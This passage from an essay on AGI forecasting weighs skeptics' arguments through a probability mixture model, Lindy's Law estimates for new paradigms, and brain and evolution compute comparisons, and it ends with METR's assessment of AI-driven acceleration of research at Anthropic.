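If T is the end of 2035, F₁ is 0.6 and F₂ is 0.25 (round numbers for illustration), someone with p = 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.53. If the skeptics' arguments lower p to 0.2, the total falls to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.32. A large drop in confidence about LLMs therefore produces a moderate drop in the probability of AGI by 2035. Even certainty that LLMs will fail cannot lower the total below F₂, or 0.25.

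The median date moves further than this may suggest. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, these figures correspond to about 10% a year when LLMs are enough and 3% when they are not. The median for the mixture is then early 2035 with p = 0.8, and late 2043 with p = 0.2. A skeptic could fairly call that nine-year difference large, though a date in the 2040s is still within the working life of most people now in the field, and even with p = 0.2 there would be a one in three chance of AGI much sooner.

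The change equals the fall in p multiplied by F₁ − F₂. If an alternative would take about as long as LLMs, F₁ − F₂ is small and the argument about architecture hardly affects the date. The same argument is decisive if the alternative would take a century. Marcus and LeCun have written far more about p than about F₂, although a forecast of a long wait depends on both.

### How long a new paradigm might take

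In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and tries to estimate how long one would take to arrive. The transformer appeared nine years ago, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

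The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the period between two advances. Suppose t years have passed since the last advance and x years remain until the next. The fraction of the period already over, t/(t + x), is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It has a 25% chance of being above three quarters, and at exactly three quarters x is a third of t. The chance that the next advance comes within x years is therefore:

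x/(t + x)

This gives a 25% chance within t/3 years and a 50% chance within t years. For an advance as large as the transformer, the chance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For one as large as deep learning, it is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within sixteen. Alexander concludes that even a convinced skeptic should give a 25% chance that the new paradigm arrives in the next three to five years.

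The present may not be a random moment. Another method is to count past advances and assume that they arrive at a constant average rate. Alexander's own list has four since 1950 that are at least as large as the transformer (neural networks, networks with several layers, deep learning and the transformer itself), or one every 19 years. At that rate, the chance of another reaches 25% after 5.5 years and 50% after 13. Counting only the three at least as large as deep learning, the waits are 7 and 18 years. These waits are longer than Alexander's, but still too short to support the claim that AGI is certainly far off.

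A more important assumption is that the next paradigm will be the right one. A new architecture could transform robotics without solving continual learning. If only half of such advances supplied what AGI needs, the chance within three years would be about 12%. If AGI needed two separate advances, each with an independent 25% chance in that time, the chance would be about 6%. The value of 0.25 used for F₂ above can be read as the 50% chance that Lindy's Law gives for a transformer-sized advance by the end of 2035, multiplied by a 50% chance that the advance is the right one.

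Alexander also has to allow time for a new idea to be developed. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. He replies that most of that time was spent building larger models, and that the computing power now exists, so any company willing to bet on a new idea could quickly train it at full scale. This is reasonable for an idea that runs well on existing chips, although engineers would still have to learn how to train it. If that took two years, he would reach a 25% chance in five years instead of three.

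He also expects the leading companies to avoid new paradigms for as long as LLMs keep improving, and to try the proposals "already lying around" once that improvement stops. This doesn't fit well with the rule, because if he is right, the years since 2017 are weak evidence of how long a serious search would take. The companies with the most computing power have not been searching. The wait could be long or very short. The missing idea may already be in print, as the ideas behind deep learning were for decades, and the remaining delay would then be the time it takes to recognise it. LeCun's design for learning from video may turn out to be such an idea.

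Alexander regards his estimate as an upper limit on the wait, since the number of AI researchers is growing and AI can increasingly help them. That is too confident, because the wait depends heavily on whether the next paradigm is the right one. But his estimate works as a reply to people who assume that needing a new paradigm means AGI won't arrive in their lifetime.

### The price of repeating a brain or evolution

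The argument from irreducibility would lower both F₁ and F₂, because it leaves simulating a brain or rerunning evolution as the only routes to AGI. Someone who accepts its premises still has to ask how much computation those routes would take.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic on a chip. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's performance takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, and that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, an 18-year childhood (about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds) takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, nearly 900 times as much.

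Carlsmith's figure is for matching what the brain does by any method. A believer in irreducibility would want to copy the activity of the neurons, which takes more computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the firing of a brain's neurons would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, and that including the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell would take about 10²². Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

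| What one repeats | Total FLOP | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A childhood, matching what the brain does | 6 × 10²³ | About 1/900 |
| A childhood, simulating neurons that fire | 6 × 10²⁶ | About the same |
| A childhood, with detailed electrical behaviour | 6 × 10³⁰ | About 11,000 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | About 200 trillion times |

The theory of irreducibility doesn't determine which row of the table applies, so "no shortcut" is compatible with almost any date. If it means simulating firing neurons, computing power is no longer the obstacle, but nobody has the wiring diagram of a human brain. If it means repeating evolution, making up a factor of 200 trillion would take about 98 years, assuming that budgets stayed the same and chips improved by 40% a year.

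Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, objects to the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argues that brains and computers use computation in different ways, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to the amount an AI will need, which depends on an algorithm nobody knows in advance. He points out that a brain also consumes about 20 watts, yet no one would have predicted AGI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010.

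Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, answered that such estimates are meant to set rough limits, not pick a year. Results since then favour Yudkowsky. Training runs passed the estimate for a childhood years ago, but none of the resulting systems learns as a child does, though some prove theorems no child could follow. The estimate for evolution is also a weak limit, because engineers can direct their search.

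The argument from computational irreducibility deserves a low probability because its step from "no shortcut" to "cannot reproduce" is faulty. Suppose a reader gives the argument a 5% chance of being sound, and assumes that AGI by 2035 is impossible if it is. The total of 0.53 then falls to 0.95 × 0.53, or 0.50. With a 20% chance, it falls to 0.42. Justifying a larger reduction would require defending the faulty step.

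### The better case for a long wait

Several writers argue for long timelines without relying on irreducibility, and their arguments bear more directly on F₂.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher formerly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to confident forecasts of early AGI. He argues that an LLM gets much of its ability from structure that people have put into their writing, whereas a general intelligence can create such structure for itself. In his view, an LLM's performance on human tasks is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to general intelligence. He adds that seeing no obstacle is weak evidence that there is none, since nobody has a theory of general intelligence that would show what is missing.

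The first part has lost force since autumn 2026. A model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduced a construction that specialists had never seen, so that model is not limited to structure it was given, at least in mathematics. The second part is still right. Without a theory of what is missing, nobody can say whether one idea remains to be found or ten. But this supports a wide range of dates, including early ones, and Benson-Tilsen himself directs the argument mainly at people who are sure.

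Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient neural networks at Carnegie Mellon University, bases his case on hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources, that the main improvements in graphics chips are nearly used up, and that scaling had perhaps one or two years left. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, for which data is slow and expensive to collect.

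Dettmers is probably right that physical work will take longer. METR is confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training computation, so progress can evidently speed up when the growth of computation does not. This is a problem for his argument about chips but doesn't refute it, since computation was still growing, and researchers might find fewer improvements if they could no longer run larger experiments. The one or two years he gave end between late 2026 and late 2027, so his prediction can be tested soon.

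*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its case on unsolved research problems, such as learning continually and learning from few examples. Researchers have had little success with these despite many years of well-funded work, so they are unlikely to solve them all in a few more years. This argument is stronger if the problems are independent. If five independent problems each had a 50% chance of being solved by 2032, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%. If one better learning method would solve most of them together, the chance would be closer to 50%.

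Now that AI has settled so many old problems in mathematics, a long failure to solve a problem is also weaker evidence than it used to be that the problem will stay unsolved. A skeptic can reasonably answer that a program can check a proof, whereas it is harder to check whether a machine has learned to learn. But researchers can still test a proposed learning method by training a model with it and scoring the result, although this is slower and more expensive than checking a proof.

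### If AI speeds up the search

After eleven weeks of work, METR estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models make it much harder to explain the data by a single jump in early 2026, though thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that such a jump could explain the data from released models alone.

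METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with a lot of uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger by comparison. Outsiders can't examine the estimate much further because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

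Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, research as a whole would not go 12 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR, who was giving his own opinion, explains why faster coding need not mean equally faster research. If a share f of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

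1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding makes up half the work (f = 0.5) and becomes 12 times faster (s = 12), the overall pace increases by a factor of 1.85. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the work, which includes waiting for experiments and deciding which ideas are worth trying, would take as long as before.

For the skeptics' case, it matters most which kind of research is accelerating. METR measured how fast existing models improve on well-specified tasks, which bears mainly on F₁. A new paradigm would have to come from open-ended research, and AI agents did badly at that in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. METR also learned that AI so far mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and contributes little by itself, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

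If the skeptic's p stays at 0.2 and research goes twice as fast until the end of 2035, the mixture's total depends on which research speeds up. If only work on LLMs does, F₁ rises from 0.6 to 0.84, F₂ stays at 0.25, and the total rises from 0.32 to 0.37. If the search for alternatives speeds up as well, F₂ rises to 0.44 and the total to 0.52. That is almost the total that someone with p = 0.8 started with, so the faster research would cancel nearly the whole effect of the skeptics' arguments. The results on open-ended research favour the lower total, 0.37, for now, though they come from models that Anthropic and OpenAI have already replaced.
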